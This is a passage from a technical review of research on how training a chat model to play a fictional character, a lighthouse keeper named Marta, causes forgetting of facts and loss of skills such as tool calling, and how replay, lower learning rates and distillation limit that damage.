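The team then tried to limit the damage by updating only parts of the network that earlier training had rarely used. This worked well for new facts, with the model keeping more than 98 per cent of its old ones, but it mostly failed for contradictions. When the team taught the model ten contradictions by updating a small number of these parts, it kept 91 per cent of the old facts but learned only 2 per cent of the new material.

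There are several reasons to doubt that one sentence about Bergen could ruin a current assistant in this way. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its small version has about 124 million weights. The same pattern appeared in the larger GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, but both of those models are also old.

In the table, ten contradictions did at least as much damage as a thousand. This raises another doubt, because more contradictions should do more damage if contradiction is the cause. The training procedure may be responsible instead. The team trained the model in large steps until it had learned each update, and contradictions took about twice as many passes as new facts. Training that hard on ten sentences might severely damage a small model whatever the sentences say. The team used the smaller sets only for contradictions, so we can't compare them with a run on ten new facts.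 However, the team also trained LoRA adapters with identical settings for both kinds of update, and contradictions still did far more damage.

The choice of names may matter too. To make sure that the new facts were new, the team had a language model invent them, with subjects such as the "Floating Academia of Zephyria". By Kaplan and colleagues' account, names like that should disturb real facts very little. Contradictions, however, reuse names the model has already learned. Part of the gap between 93 and 18 per cent could therefore come from how similar the subjects were to those of the real facts, rather than from contradiction itself. That would also explain why new facts looked nearly harmless here, when Qwen lost 15 points after training on 8,000 facts about ordinary places and works.

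Finally, the model had learned the 2,000 old facts only recently, during the experiment, as one short statement each, whereas it had learned about Oslo in pretraining from many different texts.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, contradicted facts of that sturdier kind. For each of 1,000 real people, companies, places and other subjects, they had GPT-4o invent a change, such as a science festival giving up its private sponsors, and write five news articles about it. They kept only changes where the model accepted the old fact and rejected the new one. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for one pass on the articles, along with real news about the same subjects and a little general text for replay.

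The models retained most of their earlier knowledge after training on five articles. When the team asked them to choose between the old fact, the new one and two other false statements, Llama chose the old fact 84 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent before training, and the new one only 6 per cent. Mistral's results were similar.

Rewording the articles in other styles, such as podcast transcripts, changed Mistral's results considerably. It chose the old fact 51 per cent of the time and the new one 29 per cent. So the rewording that helps a model learn a story also appears to weaken its knowledge of the true facts that the story contradicts. These scores cover only the contradicted facts, not unrelated ones like those GPT-2 lost.

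### The lighthouse and the capital

The subject of "Marta keeps the Skarv lighthouse" did not appear in the model's earlier training data, so the sentence has no existing answer to replace. The risk is to facts about related subjects, such as real Norwegian lighthouses and people with similar names, and mainly to those the model had only partly learned. Training on one such sentence should have very little effect. The assistant may also become more likely to name a keeper for any lighthouse a user mentions, which is a fault even if it hasn't lost any facts.

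"The capital of Norway is Bergen" is different because the model already has an answer, which training has to make less likely. The new statement has the same subject as the old one, so the overlap is complete and only the true answer's lead in probability protects it. Oslo's lead is very large. Training once on a handful of versions of the summary, at a low learning rate, would probably leave "Oslo" in place, as training on Li and Goyal's articles did for most old facts. Training on hundreds of versions would probably displace it, and false capitals can also disrupt later decisions that depend on them.

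A developer can look for such sentences before training. Clemente and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort statements into familiar, new and contradicting, using the activations and weight changes each one produced in GPT-2. The classifier was right about 95 per cent of the time. The odd names in the new statements may have made the task easier than it would be with Marta's story, where a lie about Bergen's harbour looks just like a true statement. A similar classifier could still help find the sentences that belong only in Marta's own replies.

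### Why some studies find almost no loss

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report contrasting results in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They continued training six base models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages that crawlers had collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. Each model's average score on thirteen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning ended within 0.01 of its starting value, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The largest drop on any one test was 0.06, on common-sense questions. Five of the six models improved on questions about news from before the cutoff.

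But an average score can stay level while many answers change. On true-or-false questions about the older news, between 8.5 and 13.1 per cent of answers went from right to wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, 8.5 per cent went from right to wrong and 8.2 per cent from wrong to right, so its score hardly moved although one answer in six changed. Across all 191 combinations of settings and tests, the models lost roughly six correct answers for every ten they gained, plus a small constant. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model that guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time and may guess differently later. The losses are therefore an upper estimate of how much knowledge disappeared.

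Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, got a much worse result from text that seems equally harmless. They trained LoRA adapters for three chat models on the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles about 100 people and places. Over ten passes, they tested the models on general knowledge and social reasoning. With the standard method, Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell from 72 to 54 per cent after two passes and to 44 after ten. OLMo 7B's fell from 64 to 54 in the first two passes, then stayed roughly level.

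The models didn't gain much in return. Llama's score on questions about the articles went from 52 to 51. OLMo's rose from 41 to 45 and then dropped to 35, even though its loss on the articles kept improving. In a longer run, the smallest model's score on new facts peaked after three to five passes and collapsed long before the hundredth.

This experiment resembles Marta's case more closely than any other in this section, because it trains a finished chat model on plain descriptive text with no chat format. The studies differ in several ways that could explain their disagreement:

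| Study | Training text | Passes | Learning rate | Effect on older knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Öncel and colleagues | 6 billion tokens of web pages | 1 | Tuned for each model | Test average within 0.01 |
| Li and Goyal | 56 million tokens of news | 1 | 0.00001 | Old fact still chosen 84% of the time |
| Kaplan and colleagues, small model | 16,000 facts, half of them new | Many | 0.00005 | 93% to 78% |
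| Mousavi and colleagues, Llama 8B | 9,171 Wikipedia articles | 10 | 0.0001 | 72% to 44% |
| Clemente and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 1,000 contradictions | Until learned | 0.0005 | 18% left |

In the table, damage rises with the learning rate. This proves little by itself because the models and tests also differ, but other evidence also suggests that higher rates do more damage. OLMo, which lost less than Llama in the Wikipedia experiment, was trained at a tenth of Llama's rate. When Öncel and colleagues trained one small model at nine rates, it recalled news best at 0.00003 and sharply worse at the highest rates.

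In the same sweep, the model's average on the general tests was still going up at the rates that damaged its recall of particular facts. A developer who uses a general benchmark to choose the settings for training Marta could therefore pick ones that wipe out facts.

The Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, may overstate how much the models forgot. The models were instructed to reply with a single letter, and a program took the first matching letter in the reply. One version of the smallest model fell to 21 per cent on the social reasoning questions, which have three options, so guessing would score about 33. Forgetting the answers shouldn't push a model below chance, so this one had probably stopped following the instruction and begun to continue the text in some other way. That is a serious fault in an assistant, but it is a loss of skill or of access to knowledge, and the knowledge itself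 may still be there.

Mousavi and colleagues trained only two kinds of matrix inside the attention layers. A similar restriction protected old facts in the quiz experiment, but here the test scores still collapsed. Training only the attention layers may therefore protect a model's facts without protecting its ability to use them in a chat.

### What to mix in

Replay probably explains much of the good result on web pages, even though Öncel and colleagues didn't use it deliberately. Crawlers return to the same sites, and only 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses in this data were new. Most of the rest was similar to the models' pretraining data, so every batch refreshed some old knowledge while adding new knowledge.

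Familiar text protects general knowledge only if it also covers a wide range of subjects. OLMo had certainly trained on earlier versions of the Wikipedia articles, but it still lost ten points in two passes over the updated ones. Those articles covered only 100 subjects and closely related topics, and the model went over them ten times. The quiz experiment had the same weakness, since training on 8,000 familiar facts protected only those facts. In the same way, adding a few articles about Oslo while training on Marta's story would protect only what the model knows about Oslo. A developer who wants to protect general knowledge needs replay text that ranges far beyond lighthouses and Norway.

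For a chat model, the replay data should also include ordinary conversations answered by the original model, like those that helped confine a trait to its prompt. Training on them is a little like self-distillation, because the original model's answers are used to keep the trained model's behavior close to the original's.

Mousavi and colleagues also tried a direct penalty for drifting from the original model. It kept Llama's general score at 69 per cent after ten passes, but the model learned almost nothing. They gave the penalty ten times the weight that Kaplan and colleagues used, and measured drift from a copy of the model saved before any training on the task. In the quiz experiment, using a copy saved that early also slowed learning, and one saved after a single pass on known facts worked best. So the penalty may still be useful for a character, but the developer would have to tune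 its weight and choose when to save the copy.

To measure how much knowledge the model lost in training, the developer can ask it the same few thousand questions before and after, and count the answers that went from right to wrong, without subtracting those that went from wrong to right. The questions should include obscure facts about subjects close to the story, such as real lighthouses. Where an answer has gone wrong, the developer can ask the question again as multiple choice to check whether the model still recognises the right answer. The set also needs some questions about people and places that don't exist, where the correct reply is that the model doesn't know them. These tests would not detect damage to skills such as tool use, which role-play training can also weaken.

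## What character fidelity costs in general reliability

An assistant should write a sorting program in Python when a user asks for one, but a model playing Beethoven should not, because Beethoven died in 1827 and could not have known Python. A model that does both jobs has to keep the skill without using it in character. Training it not to use the skill in character, or simply to sound like Beethoven, can damage the skill.

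### Teaching a character what not to know

Shao and colleagues trained a model on scenes from Beethoven's life, but it still answered when an interviewer asked how to write quicksort, a standard sorting method, in Python. They therefore added fewer than 100 scenes of bewildered characters, which they call "protective scenes", for each character. With these scenes in its training, the Beethoven model replied that it didn't understand the question. The effect carried over to questions that the scenes had not covered. ChatGPT, playing Beethoven from a description, claimed not to know Python but then explained how sorting resembles arranging notes.

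In 2023, Shao and colleagues tested only how believably their models played characters, using GPT-3.5 to score interviews. They did not test the models' programming. They started from LLaMA 7B, a base model with no assistant persona, and trained a separate copy for each character. They repeated the scenes up to ten times during training and let the models overfit because the replies seemed better that way. This may well have reduced the models' general skill.

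Later work treats ignorance as something a character shows, regardless of what the model knows. *CHARM* (2026) distinguishes between failing to recognise that a question is beyond the character's knowledge and recognising this but answering anyway. Only the first error calls for teaching the model more about the character.

A model playing a character can also refuse questions the character could answer. A test made up only of questions the character couldn't answer would miss this and give full marks to a model that refuses everything. *Staying In Character* (2026) avoids this problem by using 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. In 2,442 of them the character could know the answer at that point in the story, and in the other 1,944 the right choice is to decline. The scoring rules in *MOA* (2025) also penalise both answering beyond the character's knowledge and refusing within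 it.

*Staying In Character* also limits the character's knowledge without changing the model's weights. Its system retrieves only memories and facts available to the character at that moment, so it doesn't have to train the model to forget anything. The model may still use what it learned in pretraining, though. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports that small formatting changes can affect whether the model stays within the character's knowledge, so a developer should test Marta in the exact format the game will use.

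### What Kuaishou's characters lost

Kuaishou directly measured how much general reliability a model loses through role-play training. The company wanted characters from a novel's world who could also operate parts of a game by calling tools, which means writing structured commands for other software to run. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* tracks Qwen3-8B, a small chat model, through each stage of training.

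The developers took 12 characters from the novel and invented 13 more for the same world. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, and a smaller model played ten types of user. The smaller model had hidden instructions on when to be awkward, change the subject, ask about the novel's world or prompt a tool call. The conversations ran from 5 to 25 turns. Kuaishou trained all of Qwen3-8B's weights on them in two passes, then used reinforcement learning to correct long, repetitive or badly formatted replies.

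This experiment is close to Marta's case, since a finished chat model was trained on one story's world and tested outside it. The main difference is that the training text was dialogue, with no plain summaries. All scores below are out of 100. The tool-use score comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and character consistency is the share of a checklist of traits and behaviours that the model showed in conversation.

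| Stage | Knowledge of the novel's world | Tool use | Consistency, novel's world | Consistency, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.90 | 24.83 | 85.14 | 85.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.10 | 12.53 | 90.92 | 86.21 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.29 | 12.55 | 90.61 | 86.02 |
| Distillation, stage 1 | 9.52 | 24.83 | 90.12 | 86.56 |
| Distillation, stage 2 | 32.86 | 24.78 | 92.08 | 86.07 |

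Supervised fine-tuning taught the model a good deal about the novel but halved its tool-use score. Consistency improved only modestly, by about six points for characters from the novel's world (repeated runs varied by about two points) and by less than one point on the full test. However, the characters became harder to talk out of their roles, and the score for resisting such attempts rose from 42.49 to 73.51.

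The sub-scores show that the model hadn't forgotten how to use tools in general:

| Task | Original | After SFT | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one call | 75.83 | 71.92 | 74.75 |
| Choose the right tool from several | 95.50 | 94.50 | 95.00 |
| Make several calls at once | 93.00 | 0.50 | 93.50 |
| Choose tools and make several calls | 89.00 | 0.50 | 83.50 |
| Make no call when no tool fits | 79.69 | 8.96 | 81.62 |

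In every column of Kuaishou's results, the overall score equals a tenth of the sum of two averages for making calls and the score for declining irrelevant tools. Its maximum is therefore 30, so the original model's 24.83 is much better than it looks. By the same formula, lower scores on multiple calls and on declining irrelevant tools account for about 94 per cent of the points lost in SFT.

The model seems more likely to have learned a new format, in which every reply that involves tools contains exactly one call, than to have lost its knowledge of tools. If it had lost that knowledge, it would probably also choose the wrong tools, but it still chose correctly 94.5 per cent of the time. The training conversations could have taught it this format if they rarely showed several calls or a tool that didn't suit the request, but Kuaishou doesn't report how often they did. If a player asked a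 Marta trained this way to light the lamp and sound the foghorn, she would do only one of the two. She might also sound the foghorn in reply to a question about her mother, which needs no tool.

If format is the problem, adding some examples that need several calls and some that need none might prevent most of the damage, but Kuaishou did not try this.

The study also did not test general factual knowledge. It measured tool use, role-play, refusals and knowledge of the novel's world, so its results can't show whether the model could still state facts such as Norway's capital. New facts can displace old ones without affecting tool calls.

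### Training the original model a second time

Kuaishou's remedy was on-policy distillation. The model that had been through SFT and reinforcement learning became the teacher, and a copy of the original Qwen3-8B became the student. Whereas SFT trains a model on text that someone else wrote, here the student writes its own reply and the teacher assesses every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to a chess engine grading each move of a game.

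The loss averages the disagreement between the two models over the reply:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_t\right]$$

Here y is a reply the student has just written, |y| is its length in tokens, and D_t is the disagreement at token t. Kuaishou measured disagreement differently in each of two stages.

The first stage covered the whole dataset and was meant to teach style and format. It turned the disagreement into a reward for each token the student wrote:

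$$r_t = \log \nu(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

ν is the teacher's probability for the token, π is the student's, and s_t is the prompt plus the reply so far. Suppose the student, playing Marta, opens with "Certainly!" with probability 0.5, and the teacher would with probability 0.001. The reward is −6.2, so training makes that opening less likely. Where the two models agree, the reward is close to zero and the student hardly changes. This stage therefore changes the student little overall, and the tool-use score stayed at its original 24.83.

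But it taught the student little about the novel, because the teacher can only assess what the student writes. If the student gives "Skarv" a probability of 0.0001 when a visitor asks where Marta works, it will write the name about once in 10,000 replies, so the teacher can almost never reward it.

The second stage used only conversations about the novel's world and compared the two models' probabilities for the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, whether or not the student had written them:

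$$D_t = \sum_{v \in \text{top } 64} \nu(v \mid s_t)\,\big[\log \nu(v \mid s_t) - \log \pi(v \mid s_t)\big]$$

If the teacher gives "Skarv" a probability of 0.9, that token alone adds 8.2 to the loss, and training directly raises the probability the student gives it. Knowledge of the novel rose from 9.52 to 32.86, and tool use stayed at 24.78.

One difficulty is that the student may begin a reply in a way the teacher never would, which makes the teacher's advice about the rest of it unreliable. Kuaishou therefore gave later tokens less weight as the disagreement built up:

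$$w_t = \max\left(0.05,\; e^{-0.1\sum_{j<t} D_j}\right)$$

After a total disagreement of 10, a token's weight is 0.37, before a final step rescales the weights to average 1. Kuaishou credits this weighting with restoring knowledge of the novel, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.86 both with and without it. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 20.00 with it and 17.14 without. The weighting may even hinder the recovery of that knowledge, because a fact the student model lacks also counts as disagreement and reduces the weight of the tokens that follow.

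### Whether the damage was repaired

Kuaishou's experiment shows a way to teach the same material with less loss of general ability, which is slightly different from its conclusion that the loss is reversible. The student was the original model, which had never lost the ability to make several calls. The damaged model served only as the teacher and was never repaired. A developer can therefore use this method only if the original weights are still available.

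*RAFT* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the original model is the teacher and holds the student close to its old behaviour while the student learns a new field. Thinking Machines tried distillation as an actual repair. It trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about internal documents, then used distillation to recover the model's earlier behaviour. The table gives the results in per cent, as the blogger Yiran copied them from the post:

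| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Documents as 70% of the mix | 36 | 79 |
| The 70% mix, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

The second row shows that training a chat model only on Marta's summaries can damage its general reliability. Mixing in other text prevented most of the damage, and distillation then recovered much of the rest without lowering the score on the documents.

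It's less clear why distillation does so little harm. Two studies attribute this to training the student on its own text. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student trained to follow a safety prompt scored about four points higher on an unrelated medical test when it learned from its own replies than when it was trained by the usual method. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise reports more forgetting when the model was trained by SFT on its teacher's successful answers.

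*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the source of the text, the measure of disagreement and the learning rate separately. It found that the learning rate governed forgetting and the source of the text didn't necessarily play a central role. Kuaishou's distillation used a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate in its SFT, so its results can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the text's source. Running SFT at the lower rate would provide the missing comparison and be much simpler than distillation, so Marta's developer should try it first.

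Newer models may also gain less from role-play training. Kuaishou repeated its experiments on Qwen3.5-9B and found no stable improvement, because that model already played characters consistently. Kuaishou suspects that its training conversations, written by an older Claude model, had become outdated. A developer who trains a recent model on old role-play data could see the full loss of reliability without any improvement in fidelity.

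### Whether an adapter avoids the cost

The LoRA adapter that Kuaishou tried and abandoned learned style easily but very little about the novel's world. It learned more at a higher learning rate, but it clearly overfitted and had no significant benefit over training all the weights. Kuaishou says methods like LoRA preserve general abilities, but gives no scores for this.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning on a narrow subject may reduce a model's general knowledge. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained adapters on a catalogue of tools, then asked the models 100 unrelated multiple-choice questions. A Qwen3 model's score fell from 75 to 46 per cent. A Gemma model's score fell from 84 to 69 per cent with a rank-8 adapter and to 67 per cent with a rank-32 adapter. With the rank-32 adapter, it lost 21 correct answers and gained four.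 The training had nothing to do with characters and the test was short, but a fall of 29 points is too large to explain by chance.

Unloading the adapter doesn't help when the model has to play Marta and use tools in the same conversation. In that case, Kuaishou's result suggests that the adapter could supply her voice while the prompt supplies the facts of her world.

### Studies that report no cost

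Several studies conclude that a model can learn to play roles without losing general ability. In *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o expanded one-line descriptions into 10,200 character profiles and wrote about 38,000 role-play examples. Some examples required the character to decline a question beyond its expertise, and others added rules about format or told the character to try anyway. The team expected forgetting, so they made half of the supervised fine-tuning examples general instructions.

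They compared the trained models with their starting points on nine general tests and concluded that the models had not lost general abilities. But the starting points were base models, which can barely follow instructions. Almost any instruction training would raise their scores. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with Humanish, a role-play model that another developer trained from Meta's chat version:

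| Test | Base model | RoleMRC, after SFT | Meta's chat version | Humanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 16.67 | 42.09 | 57.67 | 55.16 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.27 | 59.30 | 68.10 | 67.05 |
| School maths | 48.98 | 56.18 | 77.41 | 71.72 |
| Competition maths | 17.78 | 12.78 | 34.10 | 33.42 |
| Average of nine tests | 38.09 | 42.17 | 49.91 | 50.59 |

The RoleMRC model's average rose by about four points, with more than two-thirds of the gain coming from the instruction-following test. Its general knowledge score fell by four points. Humanish's results are more useful to Marta's developer because it began as a finished chat model. Its average rose slightly, but only because it gained nine points on a set of difficult science questions where Meta's version had scored very low. It lost nearly six points on school maths.

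Two other studies found small losses in models that had started as finished assistants. *RoleCDE* (2026) trained two such models to make decisions as particular characters would. Their scores for maths, general knowledge and avoiding common misconceptions changed little, although the Llama model dropped moderately on difficult science questions. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), training on answers from malicious characters left MMLU scores almost unchanged, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered them across subjects. Playing a character evidently doesn't have to damage what a model knows. But these are multiple-choice and maths tests, and Kuaishou's model might have done well on them too, since its worst losses were in deciding how many calls to make.

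Cheng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *PsyMem*, also report that they limited the loss of general capabilities. They trained two chat models on dialogue from 539 novels, with each character described by 26 psychological scores. They use "general capabilities" to mean how coherent, consistent and human-like the role-play dialogue is. They did not test facts, maths or tool use, so the study can't show whether the models stayed reliable as assistants.

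The paper does show that the format of the mixed-in data affects coherence. Llama 3.1 8B's coherence score was 99.0 before training. It fell to 82.2 when the team mixed in ordinary chatbot conversations, but only to 95.6 when they first rewrote those conversations as role-play by giving each speaker a psychological profile. About 1,500 rewritten examples worked best for the Qwen model, and 3,000 were worse. General text in the character's format apparently helps the character stay coherent. Marta's developer would still need ordinary conversations without any character, because those preserve the assistant's usual behavior.

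### When training for correct answers weakens the character

Training a model to reason better can also reduce its character fidelity. Many developers now do this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026), this training made models less sensitive to the persona in their prompt, which helped their maths but made them worse at playing characters.

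The team measured sensitivity to personas with a persona stability score, which is the model's accuracy under its worst persona divided by its accuracy under its best. A score of 1 means the persona makes no difference. The 16 personas included experts, job roles and levels of education. The team also asked a judge model which of two models sounded more like a kindergartener while solving maths problems. The judge chose Llama 3.1 8B in 50.2 per cent of comparisons and the much larger Qwen3-32B, which had been trained on checkable answers, in 33.0 per cent. Those models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same school maths problems by different methods. The persona consistency figures in the table come from a separate role-play test.

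| Training | Competition maths, average (%) | Competition maths, worst persona (%) | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 28.6 | 3.19 |
| SFT on worked solutions | 34.6 | 30.3 | 2.53 |
| SFT on solutions in a persona's voice | 37.4 | 24.8 | 3.31 |
| Checkable answers | 46.8 | 34.0 | 3.06 |
| Checkable answers, with persona prompts | 47.1 | 41.0 | 3.41 |

Rewarding correct answers lowered persona consistency only slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06. SFT on ordinary worked solutions did far more harm, and made the maths worse as well. Oh and colleagues explain the effect of the reward with a simplified model in which each answer has a style, s. Training changes the probability of that style to roughly

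$$\pi^*(s \mid c) \propto \pi_0(s \mid c)\,\big[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s, x)\big]$$

Here c is the prompt, π₀ is the model before training, and μ is the chance that the model solves problem x when writing in that style. The constant β controls how far training may move the model. If β is 0.5, a style that succeeds 90 per cent of the time gains about four times as much weight as one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A small child's way of talking rarely leads to a correct proof, so training gradually filters it out, even though the reward does not score style.

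The remedy was to put a randomly chosen persona in the prompt of every training problem and leave the reward unchanged. The resulting model beat the original on both maths and persona consistency, so the two aims don't always conflict.

However, the stability score rewards a model whose ability stays the same whatever persona it adopts. It is highest when the kindergartener solves competition problems as well as the professor. Shao and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of out-of-character ability in Beethoven, and *EvolvingWorld* (2026) similarly counts it as a flaw if a medieval peasant discusses quantum physics. Training with random personas suits a developer who wants a maths tutor with Marta's voice. To keep Marta true to her own story, the developer would also have to reward the model for not knowing answers that she wouldn't know.

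### Roles cost something without any training

A model loses some reliability as soon as a prompt assigns it a role. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took requests from real chat logs in which users had asked the model to answer in a role such as cardiologist or data scientist. They made two versions of each request, with and without the role, and added the same checkable rules to both, such as a ban on commas or a limit of eight sentences.

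All eight models broke the rules more often when given the role. The share of replies that followed every rule fell by between 17 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 30 points, for Llama 3.3 70B. Longer answers did not explain the drop. Compliance fell more for rules about the content of the reply than for rules about its form. But seven of the eight models gave answers with more expert depth, by as much as 20 points for the smallest Qwen model, though by only one point for Llama.

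The roles also slightly increased unsupported details, such as invented statistics, in six of the models. That effect disappeared when the team controlled for reply length. A model playing an expert writes more, so it has more chances to make something up.

These were professions, and a lighthouse keeper who distrusts visitors might affect a model differently. Still, the result changes how a developer should measure what training does to reliability. If the trained Marta exceeds a limit of eight sentences, the original model might have exceeded it too with "You are Marta" in its prompt. The developer therefore needs to test both models with and without that prompt. Any difference between the models with the prompt comes from training the character, and a difference without it means the training has also changed the assistant.
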